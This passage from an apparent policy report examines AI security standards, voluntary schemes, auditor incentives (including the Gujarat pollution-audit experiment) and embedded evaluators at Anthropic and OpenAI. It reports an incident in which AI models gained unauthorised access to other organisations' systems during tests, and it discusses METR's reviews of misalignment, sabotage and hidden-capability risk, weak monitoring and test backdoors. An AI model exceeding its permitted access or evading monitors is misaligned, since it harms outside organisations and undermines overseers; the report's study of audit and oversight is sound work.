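| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security requirements | Adopted December 2025 | A companion document covers assessment |

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is explicitly voluntary. It organises risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and covers fairness, privacy and safety as well as security. On security, it calls for organisations to evaluate their systems and document the results, but sets no level that a system must reach.

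*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes into more detail. It takes NIST's existing list of cybersecurity goals and considers what each means for securing AI, using AI in cyber defence and resisting attackers who use AI. It gives each goal a priority from 1 (highest) to 3. Some of the advice would help the utility directly. Under the draft, the utility should give its agent a unique identity, so that staff can trace what the agent did, and only the permissions it needs. It should also isolate any code the agent writes when running it, require approval for it, or forbid it. For many other goals, the draft says only that standard practices apply. NIST held working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026, and its *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" in mid-November.

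The overlays are meant to be the most practical of the NIST documents. They start from a large catalogue of security controls that US agencies already use and explain how to apply them to AI. The outline by NIST (2026) includes an example close to the utility's case, a model that reads sensor data, predicts equipment failures and orders maintenance. However, NIST assumes in the outline that a security failure would have a "moderate" impact. On the US government's scale, a failure that could kill people has a "high" impact, and many control-room and weapons systems belong in that category. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption.

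NIST planned to publish the first overlay for comment by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027, if resources allowed. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page updated on 20 October, lists the concept paper and the outline but no public draft. NIST says organisations will be free to adopt "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as suit them.

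The critical-infrastructure profile is at an even earlier stage. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) names the right problems for a control room, including old equipment, predictable behaviour and safe failure. Its examples include controllers that fall back to a safe state and diagnostic tools that can show where their recommendations came from. These are aims, and an operator cannot yet comply with them. On 9 November NIST (2026) also released a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December. Shared terms will help whoever writes the requirements later.

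ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) is the most concrete of the finished documents. It sets out 13 principles covering AI systems from design to disposal, and assigns duties to developers, operators and the people who control the data. An operator must rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use. If it chooses a poorly documented model, it must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add safeguards.

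In a standard of this kind, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Two of the six provisions in the principle on testing are requirements. Developers shall test what they release, and operators shall test before deployment. The other four are recommendations, which include using independent testers and sharing the findings with operators. A supplier could therefore test its own model, keep the results to itself and still conform to this part of the standard.

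ETSI also lets operators weigh the cost of a safeguard against their own risk tolerance. An operator could follow this provision and still spend far less than the public would want, as in Gordon and Loeb's model.

### How firmly must a supplier protect the weights?

The protection of model weights is a good test of how precisely each document states its requirements.

- The AI Risk Management Framework mentions the theft of models as a security concern but prescribes no protection against it.
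- The Cyber AI Profile makes protecting stored data a top priority and recommends the same encryption and backups as for other software. It does not mention weights in that goal.
- NIST's overlay outline limits automated accounts to the particular data, model files and computers they need. It also covers attempts to extract a model by querying it.
- The critical-infrastructure profile has no requirements yet.
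- ISO/IEC 42001 has no control specifically for weights. A company may decide from its risk assessment that they need protection.
- ETSI requires developers to "put proportionate protections in place" where weights could be confidential.

Only ETSI explicitly requires protection of weights, but two auditors could disagree about what protection is proportionate. One might accept a password and an encrypted disk, while the other might expect defences against a foreign intelligence service. ETSI also sets some firmer requirements, such as separate development environments and limits on access through a model's public interface. Developers who share model files must also publish cryptographic hashes of them.

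A thief could use a utility's forecasting model to find the inputs that make it miss an overload, even if the model was trained only on published demand figures and weather records. Megas and colleagues write in the Cyber AI Profile that a model is generally as sensitive as the data used to train it and the data it can reach in use. This rule of thumb could mislead a utility into giving the forecasting model little protection.

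RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) shows what a more precise requirement might look like. It defines five security levels by the attacker each should withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states making a top-priority effort. It also recommends specific measures, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. A defence ministry can name a level in a contract, and an auditor can count the copies. It is hard to prove that a company would withstand a determined state, but if the company claims that level of security, the buyer at least knows what it has promised.

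### Do voluntary schemes change behaviour?

The chemical industry offers some of the best evidence, because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions since the late 1980s. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry faced strong pressure to improve. Its US trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership. In the early years the association did not require outside audits, and it expelled nobody for failing to comply.

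Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using records from about 3,600 factories between 1987 and 1996. They compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and improved no faster than non-members. In some analyses, they improved more slowly.

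Companies had chosen whether to join, which complicates the comparison. A heavily polluting company might have joined to improve its reputation, and might have polluted even more without the programme. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to separate the programme's effect from that choice. They estimated that membership raised a factory's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, but a companion study of theirs estimated that it reduced accidents by roughly two thirds. This may be because an explosion harms the company's own plant and workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, a voluntary scheme for AI would do more to prevent losses to a utility than losses to the city it supplies.

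Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014, requires much less but checks compliance more directly. Its five controls are firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malware, and prompt updates. At the basic level, a company answers a questionnaire, a senior manager signs it, and an outside assessor reviews the answers. At the "Plus" level, an assessor also tests the company's machines. Both certificates last 12 months.

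The government reports that organisations with the controls in place make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims, but careful companies are also more likely to seek a certificate. This selection could produce the same difference even if the scheme had no effect. For example, if 1% of careful companies and 12.5% of careless ones made a claim each year, and only the careful ones obtained certificates, certified companies would make 92% fewer claims. In a 2024 government survey, only about 3% of businesses said they followed the scheme, which left plenty of room for such selection.

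A case in which companies had no choice about certification is more persuasive. St James's Place, a British wealth manager, required the more than 2,000 small advisory businesses in its network to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and it reported an 80% fall in security incidents. There was no similar network without the rule for comparison, so some of the fall could have other causes. But selection cannot easily explain it, because careless businesses had to take part too. Both figures mostly reflect ordinary crime against office computers, and the scheme does not test whether an AI agent follows a planted instruction.

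CISA's Secure by Design pledge relied on publicity alone. In May 2024, 68 software companies promised to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals, including wider use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), fewer default passwords and faster installation of patches. More than 200 other companies signed later. Each company chose its own measures and reported its own progress, and CISA could not penalise companies that did nothing.

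Several signatories published detailed accounts of their work, but it is hard to know how much of it resulted from the pledge. Amazon's cloud division, one of the first to sign, had already announced in October 2023 that it would require multi-factor authentication for its customers' most powerful accounts, so it could report that as progress without changing its plans. When the first year ended in May 2025, CISA did not publish an assessment of which companies had kept their commitments. Two of the officials who had led the initiative, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, had left the agency the month before. A pledge that depends on a public agency's attention is much less effective when the agency's priorities change.

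### The Delve allegations

Certificates should be harder to fake than pledges, because an outsider has to sign them. In March 2026 an anonymous author known as DeepDelver accused Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, of undermining this outside check. Delve helped companies prepare for ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls as they stood on one date or over several months.

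Drawing on leaked documents, the author alleged that Delve had generated evidence of meetings and tests that never took place, written the auditors' conclusions in advance, and sent customers to firms that approved them with little checking. Delve denied the accusations. It said that independent auditors issued the reports and that it gave customers templates, as other compliance companies do.

The leaked material did not settle whether records had been fabricated. Near-identical wording in hundreds of reports is consistent with fabrication, but also with heavy use of templates, which is common in this business. To prove fabrication, an investigator would have to show that a particular recorded event, such as a security meeting, did not happen and that Delve or the auditor knew. The anonymous post raised serious questions for the auditors, but it did not prove the accusation against every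 report that Delve had helped to produce.

LiteLLM, the gateway whose compromised releases spread that month, was a Delve customer. Its website advertised ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, and TechCrunch reported that it had obtained them through Delve. Within a week of the compromise, LiteLLM announced that it would leave Delve, redo the compliance work with a competitor and choose its own independent auditor.

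None of this shows that a false certificate caused the compromise. The attackers got in through the Trivy scanner, which many well-run companies trusted, and an honest auditor sampling LiteLLM's records could easily have missed the danger. The second compromise, in October, came long after LiteLLM announced its break with Delve. But the utility would have seen the same two badges on LiteLLM's website whether or not anyone had done the audits properly. To find out which was true, it would need to read the full report, look up the certifier's accreditation and ask what the auditors had tested.

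### How voluntary standards harden

A voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice, and large customers are often the first to insist on it. Since October 2014, the British government has required Cyber Essentials certification from suppliers on certain contracts, including many that involve personal data, so a supplier that refuses to get certified gives up that work.

Insurers can make a voluntary safeguard a condition of paying a claim. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers said the manufacturer used it only for the firewall. The two companies agreed to cancel the policy, so the manufacturer lost its cover over an inaccurate statement about a safeguard that no law had required. Travelers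 found the error only after the attack gave it a reason to check.

Courts and legislatures use standards to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company has a defence against certain data-breach lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's or ISO/IEC 27001. Since January 2026, Texas's AI law has offered a similar defence to companies that substantially comply with NIST's profile for generative AI. KPMG (2026) expects that regulators may come to use the Cyber AI Profile as a similar benchmark of diligence.

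Following common practice does not always protect a company from liability. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two American tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners fitted radios at the time, but the court held the two tugs' owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. A court could reason the same way about a utility that never tested its AI agent for hijacking, even if no standard required the test.

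Vague wording becomes a bigger problem once money depends on it. A company that only wants advice can interpret "proportionate protections" sensibly, but if winning a contract or a lawsuit depends on those words, it has a reason to choose the cheapest interpretation it can defend. The drafters may never have intended their text to be used for awarding contracts or deciding lawsuits.

### The case in the 2026 US cyber strategy

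*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, which the White House published in March 2026, makes a case for relying less on mandates. One of its six pillars is "common sense regulation". The strategy argues that cyber defence should not become a "costly checklist" that delays preparation and response, and it promises to streamline rules, reduce the compliance burden, address liability and align regulators with industry. It also calls for closer work with the private sector and for securing the technology on which AI runs, including data centres.

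The argument has some merit. A security team that spends its week collecting screenshots for several regulators has less time to look for intruders, and a rule about particular tools can stay in force after those tools stop being useful. Voluntary guidance can also include promising but unproven advice that a regulator would hesitate to impose.

The strategy is less convincing on speed. NIST had not published a draft of its voluntary overlays four months after the planned date, even as AI models were getting much better at breaking into networks. Checklists can also be inexpensive. A very small British company can have its five Cyber Essentials controls assessed for a few hundred pounds. The companies least likely to volunteer may also have the weakest security, and the strategy's promise to reduce the burden of compliance gives them no new reason to volunteer.

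## Independent audits: what makes an auditor report the truth

Companies usually pay their own auditors, as they do their certifiers, and the allegations against Delve suggest how serious this conflict of interest can become. Economists have measured what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor, although they studied polluting factories in India rather than AI companies.

### From scope to consequence

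Suppose the utility wants an outside body to audit the company that supplies its control-room tool. They first agree on a scope, which lists the systems and risks the auditor will examine. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, explain how an auditor can assess the system in scope correctly and still be wrong about the company. A supplier might submit its best-known product while a version built for one customer runs with wider permissions. Components that pass separately can also be unsafe together. An auditor who tests only the customer interface learns nothing about how well the supplier protects the model weights.

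The auditor also needs criteria to judge the system against. It is easy to tell whether a supplier meets a rule that every administrator must use multi-factor authentication, while ETSI's "proportionate protections" leave the auditor to decide how much is enough. Without enough access, the auditor can only read the supplier's account of how it meets the criteria. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and read its answers. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count it against a company if it withholds something without good reason.

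Nobody can inspect every machine and log, so the auditor takes a sample and judges what the findings mean. Three unpatched servers might be an oversight or a sign that nobody is in charge of patching, and honest auditors can disagree about which. The auditor then writes a report, often in two versions. The supplier's board may get one that describes every flaw, while the utility gets a page with the scope and the conclusion. Failing the audit must have consequences, or the supplier can file the report and change nothing. For example, the utility might withhold payment until a second visit confirms the repairs.

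### What a random sample finds

If 5% of a supplier's machines are misconfigured, an auditor who checks 30 at random will find at least one bad machine about 79% of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰). Raising this to 95% would require checking 59 machines. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every misconfiguration. An auditor who misses half of them would find at least one in a sample of 30 only about 53% of the time.

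Sampling is much better at detecting widespread carelessness than sabotage. If an intruder has altered one machine in 1,000, a sample of 30 has a 3% chance of including that machine. If the supplier picks the 30 machines, these figures don't apply, because the supplier can leave out the ones it is worried about.

The sample also has to come from a complete list. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were meant to run offline, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.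 Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose a firm saves $0.6 million a year by ignoring a security rule. An auditor visits one year in three and catches the violation on half of those visits, so the firm's chance of getting caught in any year is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. If the firm cares only about money, it will comply only when one sixth of the penalty is more than $0.6 million, which means the penalty must exceed $3.6 million.

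If the auditor deliberately overlooks violations and catches only one in ten, the yearly chance of detection falls to 1/30 and the penalty must exceed $18 million. Sending the same auditor every year would lower that figure to $6 million, still more than would be needed with a diligent auditor who visited every third year. Raising the penalty is also a problem, because a small supplier may not have $18 million, and the more a firm stands to lose, the more it will pay an auditor to keep quiet.

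### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure its pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although the system had several safeguards meant to keep auditors honest. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

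In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants reporting a payment had spent an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on an audit. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, but sampling a typical textile plant properly would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors therefore seem to have reported measurements they never took.

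Together with the regulator, the researchers tried a different system at about half of the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, which they picked at random. The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
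- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare reported and true pollution in both groups.

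| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant would appear compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

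The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them, so the improvement cannot be due only to better auditors joining the new scheme. Far more of the auditors' readings than the back-checks still fell just under the limit, however, so some false reporting continued.

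About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group were also polluting less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants cleaned up most, while the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. This is consistent with the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or power at about one plant in ten. Very dirty plants therefore had a strong reason to clean up once reports were honest, but plants slightly over the limit did not. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

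Duflo and colleagues made the changes together, so they could not say how much each contributed. However, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when accuracy began to affect their pay. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state.

### What carries over to AI security

Before the experiment, Gujarat already certified auditors, required rotation and could strike auditors off, but its audits were still unreliable. Accrediting AI auditors offers similar safeguards, so it would probably not be enough either. An industry body or regulator could also collect fees from AI suppliers, choose each auditor by lot and pay a second team to repeat part of the work.

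The measurements are harder to copy in AI audits. Pollution can be measured against a legal limit, and two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings. But two skilled testers who attack the same AI agent may find completely different flaws, so a disagreement between them does not show that either was dishonest or careless. Paying them to agree could even encourage both to stick to routine tests.

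A buyer could instead test the auditor with flaws the buyer already knows about. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the person paying a monitor secretly changes the conditions and sees whether the monitor reports the change. A defence ministry could do this by secretly including a model with a harmless backdoor among those it sends for audit. An auditor who reports nothing has either not looked or lacks the skill to find the backdoor. An auditor who does report it could still miss a real one, because an attacker may use a kind of backdoor that the ministry never thought of.

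Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and a regulator that could close plants. AI has far fewer qualified auditors, and random assignment protects less when the same few firms are repeatedly chosen. Even in Gujarat, plants knew the date of each audit visit in advance and could run their cleaning equipment properly that day. An AI supplier could likewise switch on extra monitoring for the week of an audit.

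Private auditors of global supply chains show similar weaknesses. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and when they had audited the factory before. Less experienced or less trained teams also reported fewer. Auditors were not assigned at random, so suppliers that paid for their own audits may have differed in ways the data did not capture. But the payment result is consistent with the Gujarat experiment, and the result on repeat visits suggests a risk for AI companies that invite the same evaluators to stay for months.

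### Four levels of assurance

A buyer reading an audit report needs to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Access | Duration | Confidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of a model, a few internal documents, some interviews | Weeks to a few months | Finds glaring failures but takes most company statements on trust | $300,000 to $600,000 |
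| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to model internals, samples of training logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Months at least | Finds negligence in the areas sampled but assumes no active deception | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Several years | Finds most concealment but could miss very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
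| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Continuous | Should detect deliberate deception even by a company with large resources | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies, which might be those that had produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

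An AAL-1 audit could show the utility that a model is vulnerable to common hijacking attacks. At AAL-2, auditors also check that the model they tested is the one customers receive, which would expose a supplier that submitted a safer version for testing. Neither level is designed to catch a supplier that has hidden a backdoor. An audit costs too much for most buyers to fund alone, but 500 utilities sharing a $1 million audit would pay $2,000 each.

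Brundage and colleagues insist that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor only from AAL-3 upwards. At lower levels they ask for disclosure, limits on financial dependence and fees that do not depend on the result, although they also want progress towards other payment arrangements by the end of 2026. The Gujarat results are a reason to introduce independent payment at the lower levels first. An AAL-1 auditor has less evidence and must rely more on judgement, so a bias towards the client would be harder for others to notice.

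### METR and Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is an unusually well-documented test of whether an AI auditor can stay independent. The work assesses the dangers of Anthropic's models and of automated AI research, but does not certify any product as secure enough for a control room. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the report.

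In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of a later report. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic based its case in that section of its *Risk Report* (2026) on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence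 suggested.

The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could assess its reasoning but could not check whether staff had run the tests as described. Anthropic could also veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. But even an unused veto can influence a review, because reviewers who hope to be invited back may soften a draft before the company sees it.

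Anthropic has since given up the veto. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', with company laptops, office space and internal tools. The company can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

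METR's first assessment with this deeper access began in August, before the announcement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than in the October announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

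The access revealed something outsiders could not have seen. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and stating that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

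*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) questions METR's independence and concludes that it is not a meaningful check, for three reasons. First, METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Second, it has too few people for the job. Third, Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has.

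METR's unwelcome findings are some evidence that friendships have not silenced it. The argument about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Even legal powers do not guarantee independence. In 2009 a review by the finance professor David Beim found that bank supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had often become too deferential to the banks.

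### OpenAI's assessors and the October dismissals

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with four organisations that test or study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Using four assessors makes it harder for one friendly relationship to shape every result. But each sees only what its scope covers, so all four could miss a problem that none of their scopes includes.

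An embedded assessor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". As the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and argued that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

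Outsiders cannot determine who is right, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence. A company can legitimately dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if the secrets went to an evaluator. But the three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If colleagues now hesitate to answer an assessor's questions, the assessor will learn less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

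Clearer rules would protect both sides. The contract between a company and its assessor could state what employees may disclose and give the assessor a confidential channel that managers cannot monitor. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected whistleblowing channels for the highest levels of assurance, but the OpenAI dispute suggests that ordinary audits need them too. The law helps only partly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to colleagues with the power to act, but it does not list outside evaluators among the protected recipients.

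### Missing criteria and scarce auditors

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. A supplier could therefore look for the auditor with the easiest tests.

Where there is no general standard, auditors can start by checking whether the supplier has kept its own promises, such as meeting one of RAND's security levels for model weights. Brundage and colleagues recommend checking such claims alongside the relevant laws and industry practice. They also suggest that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they begin, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. This approach is weakest when a supplier promises very little, in which case the buyer would have to put its own requirements in the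 contract.

Audits require people who understand AI, security and auditing, and many of the best qualified own shares in the companies they would examine. The US defence department has had a similar shortage of CMMC assessors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the audited company but let other specialists contribute if they disclose their shares. They also propose training university researchers to do some of the work.

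Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. This could train many auditors, but Accenture is also Anthropic's commercial partner, and independence rules are meant to limit such ties. In other kinds of auditing, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees raises doubts about the firm's independence. An auditor whose only clients were five AI developers paying equal fees would earn 20% from each and exceed both limits.

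### Audits that go out of date

A supplier can change a model's instructions, filters or connected tools within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit conclusion to specify the version and settings it covers and to lapse after a significant change. Auditors could review a company's management once or twice a year, examine each major release, and use automated monitoring for the parts that change daily. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be before an audit expires.

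The utility can solve part of the problem itself by keeping the audited version in service until the auditor has repeated the main tests on the new one. The AISI tests showed that automated attacks have become cheap enough to make repeat testing practical. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, and the auditor would run the tests afterwards.

### Auditors as targets for spies

An auditor with deep access to several AI companies may hold lists of their unfixed security flaws, details of their defences and perhaps a way to reach their model weights. A foreign intelligence service might find it easier to break into the auditor than into each company. Attackers have already used a security tool, the Trivy scanner, to reach LiteLLM.

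Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work on company premises or on secured and monitored devices, and that each team member see only part of the sensitive material. They also want to prevent the audited company from watching the tests, since it could otherwise train its models to pass them. These aims can conflict. For example, a laptop issued by Anthropic helps protect the company's secrets, but a company can usually monitor its own laptops.

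Special hardware may eventually let an auditor test a company's model without revealing the tests to the company or the model to the auditor. Anthropic and AISI have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but as of January 2026 only on small systems outside commercial use. For now, a defence ministry that wants an audit of a classified system needs auditors with security clearances, which further shrinks the already small pool of qualified people.

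## US defence contractors: from self-assessment to audits and back

The US Department of Defense has kept much the same security requirements for its contractors since 2017 but has changed its plans for who should check compliance. It first relied on contractors to assess themselves, then prepared to require outside audits, and in July 2026 suspended that plan four months before most of the audits were due to become compulsory. This is the closest thing to a real comparison of self-assessment and audits in defence, but it is much rougher than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned contractors at random and the audits had barely begun.

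About 200,000 companies supply the US defence department, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Many hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not secret but which the government requires them to protect. Drawings of a missile part are one example. In August 2026 IEH Corporation, which makes connectors for the Patriot and THAAD missile defence systems, found that an attacker had used phishing to get into an employee's mailbox. *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a running record kept by the compliance software company Secureframe, reports that the mailbox gave access to purchase orders and engineering documents, although IEH found no evidence that the attacker had copied them. Such suppliers are often small, but a spy who reads enough of their email may not need to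 break into the company that builds the missile.

### Taking contractors at their word

Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) have had to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, which include training staff, controlling who can log in and keeping records of what users do. Contractors assessed themselves, and from late 2020 many also had to enter a score in a government database.

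In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements, and GAO says this led the department to create its certification scheme, CMMC. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a second review by the inspector general, in 2022, found that all ten research contractors it examined fell short. Ten organisations are too few to give a failure rate for the whole industry. Consultants often quote a 75% failure rate among contractors that government assessors have checked, but they usually give no source.

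Self-assessed scores can be far too high. LOGZONE, a contractor in Alabama, gave itself the maximum score of 110 in October 2021. Government assessors visited in 2024 and scored it −170, close to the minimum of −203, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026).

Another contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the true score was −142, but it did not correct the database until June 2023, after the government had sent it a subpoena. Prosecutors choose the worst cases, so most contractors' scores are probably much more accurate. But both companies had near-perfect scores in the database, and a buyer could not tell them from a company that had met the security requirements.

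### Three levels and who checks them

Congress called for a common framework in the defence act for fiscal 2020. Contractors complained that the first version was complicated and expensive, and in 2021 the department told GAO that it would suspend its pilot and start again. A simpler version became final in October 2024 and began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025. It has three levels, and a contractor's level depends on the information it handles.

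| Level | Information | Requirements | Who was to check | Who checks since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public details of a federal contract | 15 | The contractor, every year | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | CUI unrelated to defence | 110 | The contractor, every three years | The contractor, every three years |
| 2 | Defence-related CUI | 110 | An outside assessment firm, every three years | The contractor, every three years |
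| 3 | CUI for critical programmes | 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years | The contractor, at Level 2 only |

Contractors at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. An outside assessor would read policies and technical records, interview employees and test selected measures. The department planned to require these assessments widely from November 2026, add Level 3 in November 2027 and cover all relevant contracts a year later. A company without the right certificate could not have won the contract, a much stiffer consequence than most voluntary schemes impose.

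The Cyber AB, a private accreditation body, authorises private firms to carry out the assessments. Its contract with the department involves no payment. Before a firm is authorised, government assessors check its own security against the Level 2 requirements. Contractors choose and pay their assessment firm, and the same arrangement produced many false readings in Gujarat.

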